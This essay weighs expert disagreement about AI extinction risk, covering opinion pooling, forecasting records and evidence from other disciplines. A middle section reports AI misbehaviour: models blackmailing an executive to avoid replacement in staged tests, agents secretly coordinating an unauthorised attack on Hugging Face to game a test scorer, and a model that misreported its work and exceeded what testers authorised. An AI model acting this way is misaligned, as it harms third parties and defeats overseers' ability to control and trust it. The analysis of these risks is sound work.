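Both rules always give a result somewhere between the highest and lowest credence. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, argue that this is sometimes a mistake. They propose a rule they call Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". For two people with credences *p* and *q*, it gives:

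*pq* ÷ (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))

Upco amounts to multiplying the two people's odds. Easwaran and colleagues mention two experts who can tell the sex of chicks but can't explain what they look for. One is 70% sure that a chick is male and the other is 90% sure. Linear pooling gives 80%, but Upco gives 95%, so even the more confident expert should become more confident after hearing the other's view. This makes sense if the two have noticed different things about the chick. Lewis's Adam and Beatrice, by contrast, had already told each other everything they knew when they disagreed about the oak.

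This simple form of Upco works when people would have said 50% without their evidence. If they started from a different probability, the combined result can be very different. Suppose two people have independent evidence about AI doom and both end up at 5%. If they started at 50%, both found strong evidence against doom, and together their evidence justifies a credence of about 0.3%. If they started at 1%, both found evidence for doom, and together it justifies about 22%. If they instead had exactly the same evidence, their agreement gives them little reason to move from 5%.

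Surveys of AI researchers don't show what probability respondents would have given before they had any evidence, and people disagree about what it should be. A reader who learns only that many experts say 5% therefore can't tell whether their agreement should move the estimate above or below 5%. Linear pooling and the geometric mean both leave it at 5%, which is reasonable if the experts share most of their evidence.

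Treating shared evidence as independent leads to obvious errors. Two people who know that a die is fair will both put the odds of a six at 1 to 5. If they multiply these odds, they get 1 to 25, although neither has learned anything about the next throw. Easwaran and colleagues offer a modified rule for people with shared background knowledge and present Upco only as a useful shortcut. A full Bayesian calculation would also need the probability that each person would report a given credence if the claim were true, and if it were false.

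*Updating on the evidence of others* explains that Upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own when the question is about an objective chance, and that laypeople can sometimes use it to resolve disagreements between experts. This use is more promising for a biased coin, where each expert has seen different tosses, than for superintelligence, where the experts mostly disagree about what the same few facts mean.

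### Weighting people by past accuracy

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a well-known method for giving better experts more weight. Experts estimate the quantities the analyst wants to find out, along with others whose true values the analyst already knows. For each quantity, they give a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. An expert whose ranges contain only four of ten known values is almost certainly overconfident, because someone with well-judged ranges would do that badly only about once in 7,000 attempts. That expert gets little or no weight. The method also gives more weight to narrower ranges, so experts can't earn weight by giving enormous ones.

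Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, instead weighted people by how much each one improved the group's forecasts. They applied this method to 1,233 people who had forecast almost 200 current events. Their weights produced better forecasts than equal weights or weights based on each person's accuracy alone. A forecaster who is slightly less accurate but makes different mistakes can improve a group's forecasts more than one who repeats what everyone else says.

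According to Huang, Broomell and Golman's *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, weighting forecasters by accuracy requires a track record and a level of accuracy that stays the same. Nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction, so an analyst would have to test people on other questions. Questions about next year's AI systems might favour people who build them, while questions about how societies dealt with earlier dangers might favour historians or superforecasters. The analyst would have to decide which questions most resemble the one about superintelligence, and much of the experts' disagreement is about this. Accuracy may also change, because someone who forecasts well while AI improves gradually could do badly if it suddenly became far more capable.

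If the world reaches 2100 without an existential catastrophe due to AI, that will be only weak evidence about whose forecast deserved more weight. A sceptic who gave the catastrophe a 0.12% chance will have given the actual outcome 99.88%, and someone who said 20% will have given it 80%. The likelihood ratio in the sceptic's favour will be only about 1.25.

The weights still make a large difference. The most confident of the same four people gives a probability of 99.99%. If the other three share the remaining weight, linear pooling reaches 90% only if the most confident person gets about 89% of the weight, while the geometric mean reaches it at about 44%. Nobody has a forecasting record that comes close to justifying a weight of 89% on a question about extinction, and no record could show whether 44% is too high.

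## What other disciplines and current AI systems show

Forecasting records can't settle the question, but economists, biologists and historians have studied parts of the argument for extinction. The argument has five steps: superhuman AI will arrive, developers won't be able to choose its goals, those goals will leave out human welfare, the AI will gain by taking control, and it will succeed. Researchers in one discipline can be right about one step without having evidence about the next.

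### Economics and the speed of change

Economists usually assume that technology improves through research, and that discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. If *A* is the level of technology, *R* is the amount of research and *k* measures how quickly discoveries get harder, a simple version is:

growth rate of *A* = *R* ÷ *A*ᵏ

With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows as *A* rises. But if AI systems do the research, and better technology provides proportionately more of them, *R* rises in proportion to *A*. If *k* is 0.5, each doubling of technology doubles research but raises difficulty by a factor of only 1.41, so growth speeds up by 41%. If *k* is 1.5, difficulty rises by a factor of 2.83 and growth slows by 29%, even though AI does all the research. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the productivity of American research halves about every 13 years,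 which suggests a *k* above 1. But a richer economy can also buy more computers, so *R* might rise much faster than *A*.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2017 that automating research could in theory produce explosive growth, but that a few tasks AI can't speed up could limit that growth. If AI did 95% of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would still take a twentieth as long. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in 2023 and thought growth of about 30% a year was plausible if AI could do most human work, but advised against being confident of it. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by less than 1% over ten years. The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because Acemoglu considered only the limited share of tasks that AI could soon do at a profit.

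Many economists also expect AI to spread slowly, because companies need time to reorganise around it. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander notes that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. He expects AI to spread faster, partly because it can install itself and train staff. He gives even odds that AI will be doing half of all knowledge work less than ten years after it becomes able to do 90% of it. But he also gives even odds that AI will be smarter than the top human geniuses in most fields within four years of reaching that 90% mark. On those estimates, AI that capable would exist while many offices were still adopting an earlier version.

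Slow adoption is therefore reassuring only if an AI system would need wide adoption to take over. A system that needed factories, robots and a place in government might depend on wide adoption, but one that could persuade people to give it what it needed might not. Alexander considers persuasion the easiest route.

Robin Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, disputes the last two steps more directly. He expects billions of AI systems and doubts that they could coordinate against humans. He also compares superintelligence to corporations, which can do far more than any individual but haven't taken over the government. One listener to a later debate pointed out that tens of millions of people coordinate well enough to form a country, and asked why AI systems should be any worse at it.

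Economists have said very little about which goals training will produce. Even Charles Jones, who has modelled the trade-off between faster growth and the danger of extinction, takes the probability of extinction as an input. People can use his model to decide how much risk to accept, but not to work out whether the risk is 1% or 90%.

### Evolution and training

Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution mainly to argue that training won't give an AI system the goals its developers want. Biologists support part of this. They distinguish the reason a behaviour evolved from the mechanism that produces it inside the animal, and the mechanism can keep working when it no longer serves that reason. Selection for survival evidently gave newly hatched sea turtles a tendency to crawl towards the brightest horizon, which once led them reliably to the sea but now sometimes leads them towards hotel lights.

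The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that evolution is the wrong analogy for AI training. Evolution changes genes, and the human genome is far too small to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution mostly builds a system that learns. Pope thinks training an AI model is more like the learning that happens within one lifetime. Parents can't fully control what their children value, but most children grow up caring about other people. A defender of Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that children are born with social instincts that nobody knows how to put into a machine.

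Kraus objected to the analogy because no engineer supervised natural selection. Animal breeding is a closer comparison, since breeders do supervise selection. In the 1950s, Dmitri Belyaev began breeding foxes in Siberia for tameness, and later generations sought out human company. Breeders selecting for flat faces have also left some dogs barely able to breathe. So people who control selection can get roughly the behaviour they want, along with serious harm they didn't intend. This comparison is limited, though, because no breeder has had to deal with an animal smarter than they are.

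All this makes it likely that training will sometimes miss its target. Yudkowsky and Soares need the stronger claim that it will miss so completely that the system doesn't care about people at all. Evolution is one example of a process missing its target, and people disagree about how closely training resembles evolution.

### AI as a normal technology

Historians of technology have many more cases to work with, and the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor drew on them in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and adopting those products. They expect adoption to take decades. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings and the way people worked.

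Narayanan and Kapoor think people worry too much about intelligence and too little about power, meaning the ability to change the world. In their view, modern humans are powerful mainly because of their technology, which will include AI. They also doubt that anyone would put an untested system in charge of something important. It would first have to work reliably in less important jobs, where a system that pursued its instructions in absurd ways would fail. They accept that a system might behave well in tests and badly afterwards, but see this as an engineering problem that developers can work on.

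This disputes the claim that an AI system would gain control, but mostly doesn't address the claim that developers can't choose its goals. It is also the part of the essay that depends most on change being gradual. A system that passed every test because it understood the tests would still be given the important job. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people should limit what any system can do, however well it has performed. That is good advice, but companies in a hurry may not follow it.

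Alexander and the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, replied that AI was already spreading in ways that didn't fit the essay. Doctors and lawyers had begun to use chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve them. The group also expected AI companies to use AI to speed up their own research long before the rest of the economy caught up.

Later in 2025, the two sides said in a joint statement that they expected AI to behave like a normal technology until someone built what they called strong AGI. They agreed that strong AGI in the near future wouldn't be normal, but still disagreed about how soon it might arrive. If they are right, a few more years of ordinary adoption won't show whether superintelligence would be dangerous.

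People can also find alarming cases in history. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026) uses historical analogies to support the case for AI risk, beginning with differences in power. James Miller wrote it with extensive help from AI, and considers it significant that a current system can help make the case against its own successors. That seems weak evidence, since the same system could presumably have helped Narayanan and Kapoor make their case. Nuclear weapons are harder to classify. People developed safeguards as they built the weapons, and civilisation has survived, but some people who study the close calls think luck played a large part.

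### Do the disciplines disagree, or are they silent?

| Discipline | Supports | Disputes | Mostly silent on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | AI could speed up research, including research on AI | AI will spread quickly; many AI systems could unite against humans | Which goals training produces |
| Evolutionary biology | Selection can produce goals that differ from what it selected for | Training resembles evolution closely enough for the analogy to hold | Whether AI would take control and win |
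| History of technology | Groups with better technology have often defeated others | People would lose control suddenly | What a machine smarter than people would want |

The disagreement is mostly about speed and control. Economists and historians have almost nothing to say about whether a superintelligent system would care about people, and biologists offer an analogy that others dispute. Habryka's warning that silence shouldn't be read as an estimate of 50% applies to this step more than to the others.

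An economist's forecast of steady growth also provides almost no evidence against the argument about extinction if it leaves out superintelligence. If the economist's model had a 95% chance of giving that forecast with the argument wrong and a 90% chance with it right, the likelihood ratio against the argument would be only about 1.06. Hanson's doubts about coordination deserve much more weight, because he has considered what many powerful AI systems would do and predicts something different from Yudkowsky.

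That lowers the number of disciplines a believer has to overrule, so Ngo's asymmetry between doom and survival is smaller than it first appears. Some asymmetry remains because two of the five steps face real objections from people who have thought about them, and these don't depend on any theory of AI's goals.

### Misbehaviour in staged tests

AI systems should be better evidence about their own goals. In June 2025, Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several companies, each playing an email assistant at an invented firm. In one scenario, emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose him in 96% of runs. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and said it hadn't seen this behavior in real use.

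Yudkowsky expected this kind of behaviour, since a system can't achieve its goal if someone replaces it. But someone who thinks language models mainly continue stories could have expected it too, because a story in which an assistant discovers an affair just before being replaced plainly sets up blackmail. The result is only slightly more probable on Yudkowsky's view.

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write code with security flaws and not mention them. The model then gave malicious answers to about a fifth of a set of unrelated questions, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. This seems to strongly support the claim that developers don't control what they get. Alexander finds some hope in the result, because if a little bad training can make a model bad in general, the model may have a broad concept of good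 behaviour, and a little good training might strengthen good behaviour in general too.

Other observations are reassuring. Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.5 as "broadly well-aligned", with low rates of undesirable behaviour. Alexander points out that people once worried that no one could teach a machine the full complexity of human values, and that language models already seem to know them. Knowing what people value is different from caring about it, as MIRI would say, but anyone who expected AI to find human values hard to learn should now be a little less worried.

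### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them.

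Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to the test, but believed that an automated scorer would reject answers obtained in the wrong way. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked, not to get the answers. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI's scorer didn't make the check the agents expected.

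Given the agents' motive, the attack supports some steps in the argument much more than others. OpenAI didn't want its agents to attack another company, so the incident is good evidence that developers can't reliably choose what their systems will do. The agents also sought unauthorised access because it would help with an ordinary task, which is how Yudkowsky and Soares expect a system's interest in power to begin. But the investigators didn't find agents pursuing a long-term goal of their own or trying to gain lasting control over people. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", although they put great effort into deceiving the scorer. At least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it.

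The attack also counts against Hanson's view that AI systems would find it hard to coordinate. Hundreds of agents divided up the work within days, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. However, a single internal model accounted for most of the activity. Copies of one model working on similar tasks have much more in common than rival companies' systems do, so Hanson could accept this evidence and still expect those systems to struggle to coordinate.

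In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she got wrong before the investigation, including the number of agents, their motive and their willingness to help each other. She now thinks the incident is more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to "full-blown AI takeover", and that within another six months AI agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. One reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete a task, and that communicating and hiding information helped them do it. This may not be much of an alternative, because Yudkowsky's argument is also about systems that try very hard to complete tasks.

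Comments on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* raise a more serious objection, that the incident is mainly evidence of a badly designed test. The report estimates that 30% to 40% of the programs in the test had no solution of the intended kind, and impossible tasks are a well-known way to make AI systems cheat. The test also told the agents to hack. A member of the LessWrong team wrote that what people saw "was already predicted long ago", but then admitted not having predicted the details.

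Both comments are partly right, and how probable the attack was depends on how we describe it. Almost everyone expected AI systems to cheat on some tests, so cheating alone has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Few people on either side expected hundreds of separate agents to cooperate on an attack in 2026. The attack probably surprised Yudkowsky less than it surprised people who thought AI failures would stay "bizarre and uncoordinated", as Alexander describes current ones. But a system planning to overthrow humanity would presumably have been more careful than these agents, which left tens of thousands of messages that investigators could read.

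The investigation had limits as well. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI chose which period and questions they could investigate, and could remove confidential material from the report. The investigators say they stand by their conclusions, but some readers on LessWrong don't consider the report independent. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future inquiries to examine whether particular training runs caused such behaviour, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. Those answers would help much more in choosing between the two views than another count of messages.

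### A shelved model and a reassuring rating

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond what testers had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

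Both sides can claim this as support. Yudkowsky can say that a more capable model turned out to be less honest even though its developer was trying to make it honest, while Narayanan and Kapoor can say that the developer noticed and kept the product off the market, as a car company would. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* also quotes OpenAI, one of the companies then calling for slower development, as saying that the industry hasn't solved alignment well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The statement is notable because it goes against OpenAI's commercial interest, but it doesn't imply that Yudkowsky's probability is right.

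Anthropic's assessments sound calmer. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released with the model in July, repeats the company's view that the more capable Claude Fable 5 poses "very low" alignment risk, and finds no new cause for concern in Opus 5. Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *Claude Opus 5*, notes that Anthropic rates the risk as very low but higher than for models it released before Claude Mythos Preview. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, which examines a similar verdict on an earlier model, praises that card's honesty but finds that some of its reassuring conclusions rest on comparisons or tests that Anthropic's own findings put in doubt.

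Even if Anthropic's low rating is accurate, it is weak evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Anthropic was judging the danger from particular models in 2026, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that those models can kill everyone. They would expect the rating to be low until shortly before it was too late. A high rating would have been more informative, because sceptics would have found it much harder to explain.

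Suppose a reader starts with a 10% credence that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, and judges four observations like this:

| Observation | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models resort to blackmail in staged tests | 90% | 80% | 1.13 |
| Hundreds of agents cooperate on an attack | 50% | 25% | 2.00 |
| A developer shelves a deceptive model | 60% | 70% | 0.86 |
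| A developer rates its models' risk very low | 85% | 95% | 0.89 |

If the observations are independent, the ratios multiply to about 1.7, and the reader's credence rises from 10% to 16%. The increase depends on the attack. Someone who blames the attack on a badly designed test, and thinks it equally likely either way, would end at 9%. These figures are illustrative, but it's hard to find plausible ones that would raise a sceptic to 90% or lower a convinced believer to 10%.

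### When both sides predict the same thing

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay from February 2026, offers a general explanation for this. It calls a probability canonical if people using any reasonable scientific model would reach about the same figure from the available evidence. The chance of a huge asteroid hitting the Earth is canonical. Astronomers have never watched such an impact, but they agree about how orbits work, so each new observation brings their estimates closer together. P(doom) isn't canonical, because people who expect doom and people who don't would both have predicted another year without a catastrophe. The likelihood ratio therefore stays close to 1, and everyone keeps roughly the credence they started with.

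The essay's example is a disagreement between Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom compares building AGI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will eventually die without AGI. Yudkowsky replied with a parable in which people welcome an approaching asteroid because they hope it will make them immortal.

Suppose Anna thinks the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of an asteroid-like model, on which the probability of extinction is 90%. Ben thinks the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of a surgery-like model, on which the probability is 5%. Anna's overall credence in extinction is 82% and Ben's is 14%. Ten years of evidence that fits both models equally well would not change either figure.

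Some evidence could even widen their disagreement. If an AI system discovers a large number of security flaws, Anna may conclude that AI is getting ahead of people's ability to control it, while Ben may conclude that the scare will lead governments to regulate AI in time. If each doubles their odds in favour of their own model, Anna moves to 86% and Ben to 9%. The essay treats the gap between such people as a random walk. If 55% of observations narrow the gap and 45% widen it by the same amount, closing it takes ten times as many observations as it would if all of them narrowed it.

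Anna and Ben could try to avoid this problem by averaging over many models instead of two, since most would presumably give moderate answers. But according to the essay, people usually give simpler models more weight, and what seems simple depends on the concepts they start with. The idea of an AI system deceiving its developers is simple in Yudkowsky's terms but complicated in the terms of someone who thinks about institutions. The two would therefore weight the same list of models very differently.

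The essay also objects to defining doom as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Nobody could confirm such a loss in any finite time, because people might always recover later. This is a good reason to ask for a clearer definition, but it does little to weaken the claim that everyone will die.

One reader thought the whole argument went too far. The reader said that aliens whose planet had never been hit could use physics to work out what would happen if they saw a Moon-sized object approaching. Similarly, a perfect reasoner could settle the question about AI from the vast amount of existing evidence about algorithms, economies and governments. The essay's author answered that the aliens would agree about how impacts work, whereas people disagree about how an AI catastrophe would come about. Even unlimited thinking time can't show which of two models is right if both predict everything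 that has happened so far.

That is correct if the models predict everything equally well, but people who explain an event easily after it has happened often didn't expect it, as Cotra found. A model that needs adjusting after each surprise gave those surprises a low probability beforehand, so we should shift credence from it to one that didn't need adjusting. The essay also claims that a thousand years of safe AI wouldn't change anyone's mind, but those years would surely refute Yudkowsky and Soares if they included AI far more intelligent than people. The likelihood ratio may stay near 1 until superintelligence arrives, but it can't stay there for long afterwards.

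The essay's remedy is for the two sides to agree on a precursor, an observable event that would have to come before the catastrophe. One example is an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing resources. The sides would also have to agree beforehand which way the event would shift their views. Nobody had done this for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, so each side could decide afterwards what it meant. But good precursors are hard to find, as participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study discovered.

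OpenAI may soon provide another chance to try. Engadget reports that it will build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as the version it shelved, using training that rewards the correct behaviour. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view should expect this to teach the models to pass the tests while keeping much of the underlying tendency, whereas someone who sees an engineering problem should expect the tendency to fade in real use as well as in tests. Both could write down a probability before the next model comes out.

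### Changes of mind that people can foresee

Many people have become more worried as AI has improved, which may seem odd if the evidence so far hardly separates the two views. Carlsmith wrote in 2023 about whether this is reasonable. A person may be able to predict which way their credence will move. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election should be 99% sure that tomorrow's newspaper will make them slightly more confident. But they can't consistently expect their credence to rise on average, because the small chance of a large fall has to balance the large chance of a small rise.

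He illustrates this with GPT-6, which was then years away. Suppose someone thought there was an 80% chance that it would be "scary smart", and that they would put doom at 50% if it was and 10% if it wasn't. Their credence at the time should have been:

0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 42%

Carlsmith suspects that many such people would have given a far lower figure because a machine that didn't exist yet didn't frighten them. He thinks he made this mistake himself. His original 5% estimate assumed a 65% chance that the relevant kind of AI would arrive, which implied that, faced with such a system, he would be 92% sure that things would turn out fine. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that.

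Some people who think AI will probably go well should still expect to become more worried for a while. If you are travelling down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill you, your overall risk of death is 8%. Before you reach that point, you will see a sign if there is no waterfall. You probably won't see the sign, and your estimate should then rise to 10%. In the same way, someone who thinks that AGI is likely but probably safe should become a little more worried each year that progress doesn't stall. But someone who goes from 8% to 50% because there was no sign has either learned something else or underestimated the danger before.

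The rule also applies to people who expect doom. Carlsmith once heard someone say, "I will accept empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort." Nobody can consistently do this. For the reader who starts at 10%, the Hugging Face attack alone would raise their credence to 18%. Using the same figures, their credence would have fallen to about 7% if there had been no attack. Anyone who became more worried in July 2026 should be able to say how much less worried they would have been after a quiet summer.

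A person who is 90% sure of doom can't consistently think there is more than a 20% chance that evidence will ever bring them down to 50%. At 99.99%, they can't consistently think there is more than a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%. Carlsmith thinks people whose old estimate was wrong should say "oops" and use the new one, rather than defend the old one just to satisfy this arithmetic. Someone who put doom at one in five million and now thinks it is 20% likely may not have seen anything very surprising in between, and the first number was probably just much too low.

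## How forecasts about AI have turned out

People who can't settle an argument by examining it can at least check how well its proponents have predicted other things. Philip Tetlock did this for politics and economics in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Yudkowsky accepts the warning about simple, overarching theories that came from this study.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

Tetlock's project took almost 20 years. According to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism, and collected more than 82,000 predictions, some in the experts' own fields and some outside them. A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, maintaining or gaining strength at the next election. As Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment*, each expert divided ten points among the outcomes according to how likely they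 seemed.

Jonah Lehrer, a journalist who interviewed Tetlock, reports that Tetlock's experts on average picked the right outcome less than 33% of the time, so random guessing would have done slightly better. Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, adds that other people did even worse and simple algorithms did better. Tetlock used "hedgehogs" for experts who relied on a single coherent framework and "foxes" for those with a more flexible and tentative style. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that the foxes forecast significantly better.

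This is a good reason to distrust anyone whose near-certainty comes from one theory. That includes Yudkowsky, and also anyone equally sure that AI must follow the pattern of every earlier technology. Two hedgehogs with opposite theories can both score worse than the foxes, even though one is closer to the truth, so the finding is a better guide to how confident to be than to which theory to reject.

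Tetlock's questions were also mostly about whether familiar things would go up, go down or stay the same. Someone who expects little change will do well on these in most years, including the years just before something unprecedented happens. So the fact that Yudkowsky reasons like a hedgehog is a reason to lower his 99% estimate, but Tetlock's results don't show by how much.

### Hanson against Yudkowsky

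In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky began a long argument about whether AI would "go FOOM". Yudkowsky thought one AI system would eventually improve itself so quickly that it would become far smarter than anything else within weeks or hours. Hanson expected many systems to improve together, along with the economy around them. MIRI later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

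Neither man claimed to know when AI of this kind would arrive, but they disagreed about many things that have since become clearer. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective from 2023, goes through about 700 pages of argument and asks whose readers would have been more surprised by what happened:

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a huge database of facts that people entered by hand, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
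| Would AI come before emulations, which are computer copies of scanned human brains? | Probably | Slightly more likely not | Yudkowsky |
| Could AI systems easily share what they had learned? | No | Yes, as their designs became more alike | Hanson |
| Would improvements to one AI project help others? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
| Did AI need much more computing power, or mainly better algorithms? | Mainly algorithms | Much more computing power | Hanson |
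| Would AI need the knowledge that people have accumulated? | Mostly not | Yes | Disputed |
| Would a few big insights be enough? | Yes, about ten or fewer | No, thousands of small ones | Disputed |

Yudkowsky's worst forecast was about computing power. He roughly estimated that a mind as smart as a human's could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps even a 1996 one. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power used to train AI systems doubled about every six months, and most of the progress depended on that growth. Yudkowsky has since blamed this dependence on the "cognitive limitations of the researchers". He may be right that a much better design is possible, but anyone who had used his view to predict AI progress in the 2010s would have been badly wrong.

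Hanson did well at predicting how much AI systems would share improvements by applying a common observation from economics, that new technologies start in many styles and converge on one. Most leading AI systems now use the same basic design, the transformer, so an improvement made for language often also helps with images or speech. Yudkowsky had relied more on his own explanation of how human intelligence evolved.

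Yudkowsky thinks events since the debate have favoured his side. His favourite example is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that became superhuman at the board game Go without studying any human games. Hanson called this a very small piece of evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without human knowledge. Language models, which are much more general, have since learned from a large share of everything people have written, which favours Hanson. Yudkowsky also says that Hanson didn't expect anything like GPT-3, a single simple system that could handle many subjects. That seems a fair point, but the retrospective found no clear prediction of such a system by Yudkowsky in the debate either.

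The final score depends on how we count. Suppose each of the first five outcomes was twice as probable under the winner's view as under the loser's. Hanson won three and Yudkowsky two, so the likelihood ratio is 2 in Hanson's favour. But the two questions about sharing are almost the same, and if we count them as one, the result is a draw. The retrospective puts Hanson slightly ahead, partly because computing power has mattered more than Cyc. Some readers thought it misread Hanson's predictions. Another reader suggested that a prediction may have been closer to astrology than to forecasting if people still disagree about whether it came true after its time has passed.

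Hanson's successes make it less likely that one system in a basement will suddenly overtake the world. They aren't evidence that such a system would be kind, because none of the seven questions is about what a superintelligent system would want.

### A gold medal in mathematics

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives Hanson less credit, because he expected AI to begin with emulations, and names Paul Christiano as the new champion of gradual progress. Christiano helped invent the method of training AI systems on human feedback. In November 2021, he and Yudkowsky looked for a disagreement that would be settled before superintelligence arrived. They found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

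Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records two forecasts of whether AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least a 16% chance, and Christiano gave it 8%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025) quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said that the company's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or the internet. A prediction market on the question eventually paid out for "yes", with Christiano's agreement.

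If we take Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%, as Christiano eventually did, the likelihood ratio is:

0.16 ÷ 0.08 = 2

Someone who had trusted the two men's views equally should now favour Yudkowsky's by 2 to 1. Someone who had put the odds on his view at 1 to 99 should move to 2 to 99, which is still only about 2%, and would need ten independent wins of this size, including this one, to get above 90%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 ÷ 0.84, or about 1.1 to 1 in Christiano's favour, because both men thought gold was unlikely.

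Even a ratio of 2 is probably too high for judging their broader theories. Christiano said beforehand that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. If there is a one in four chance that the forecasts differed because of the two men's theories, and both theories otherwise imply a 12% chance of gold, the ratio falls to 0.13 ÷ 0.11, or about 1.2. One reader of the bet suggested 1.05.

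The problems also happened to suit AI systems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already do, while the sixth was much harder than anything they had done. Christiano had raised his estimate to allow for something like this, because in some years solving the easier problems is enough for gold.

He also wrote down in advance how a gold medal would change his other beliefs. He expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to about 50%, roughly doubling the odds in each case. People on both sides could record such expectations much more often, since doing so prevents them from deciding afterwards that a surprising result was irrelevant.

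### The superforecasters' mistake

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they spent four months on four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Longterm Wiki reports that the median expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

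Nobody can score those estimates yet. But the tournament had 172 questions, and by mid-2025 the answers to 38 of them were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI progress that actually occurred:

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
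| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

On average, the experts had given these outcomes a probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by much more. The four results clearly aren't independent, because language models improved faster than people expected and this affected all of them. If they were independent, the ratios of the experts' probabilities to the superforecasters' would multiply to about 65 in the experts' favour. If they amount to a single surprise, the ratio is only between 2 and 4.

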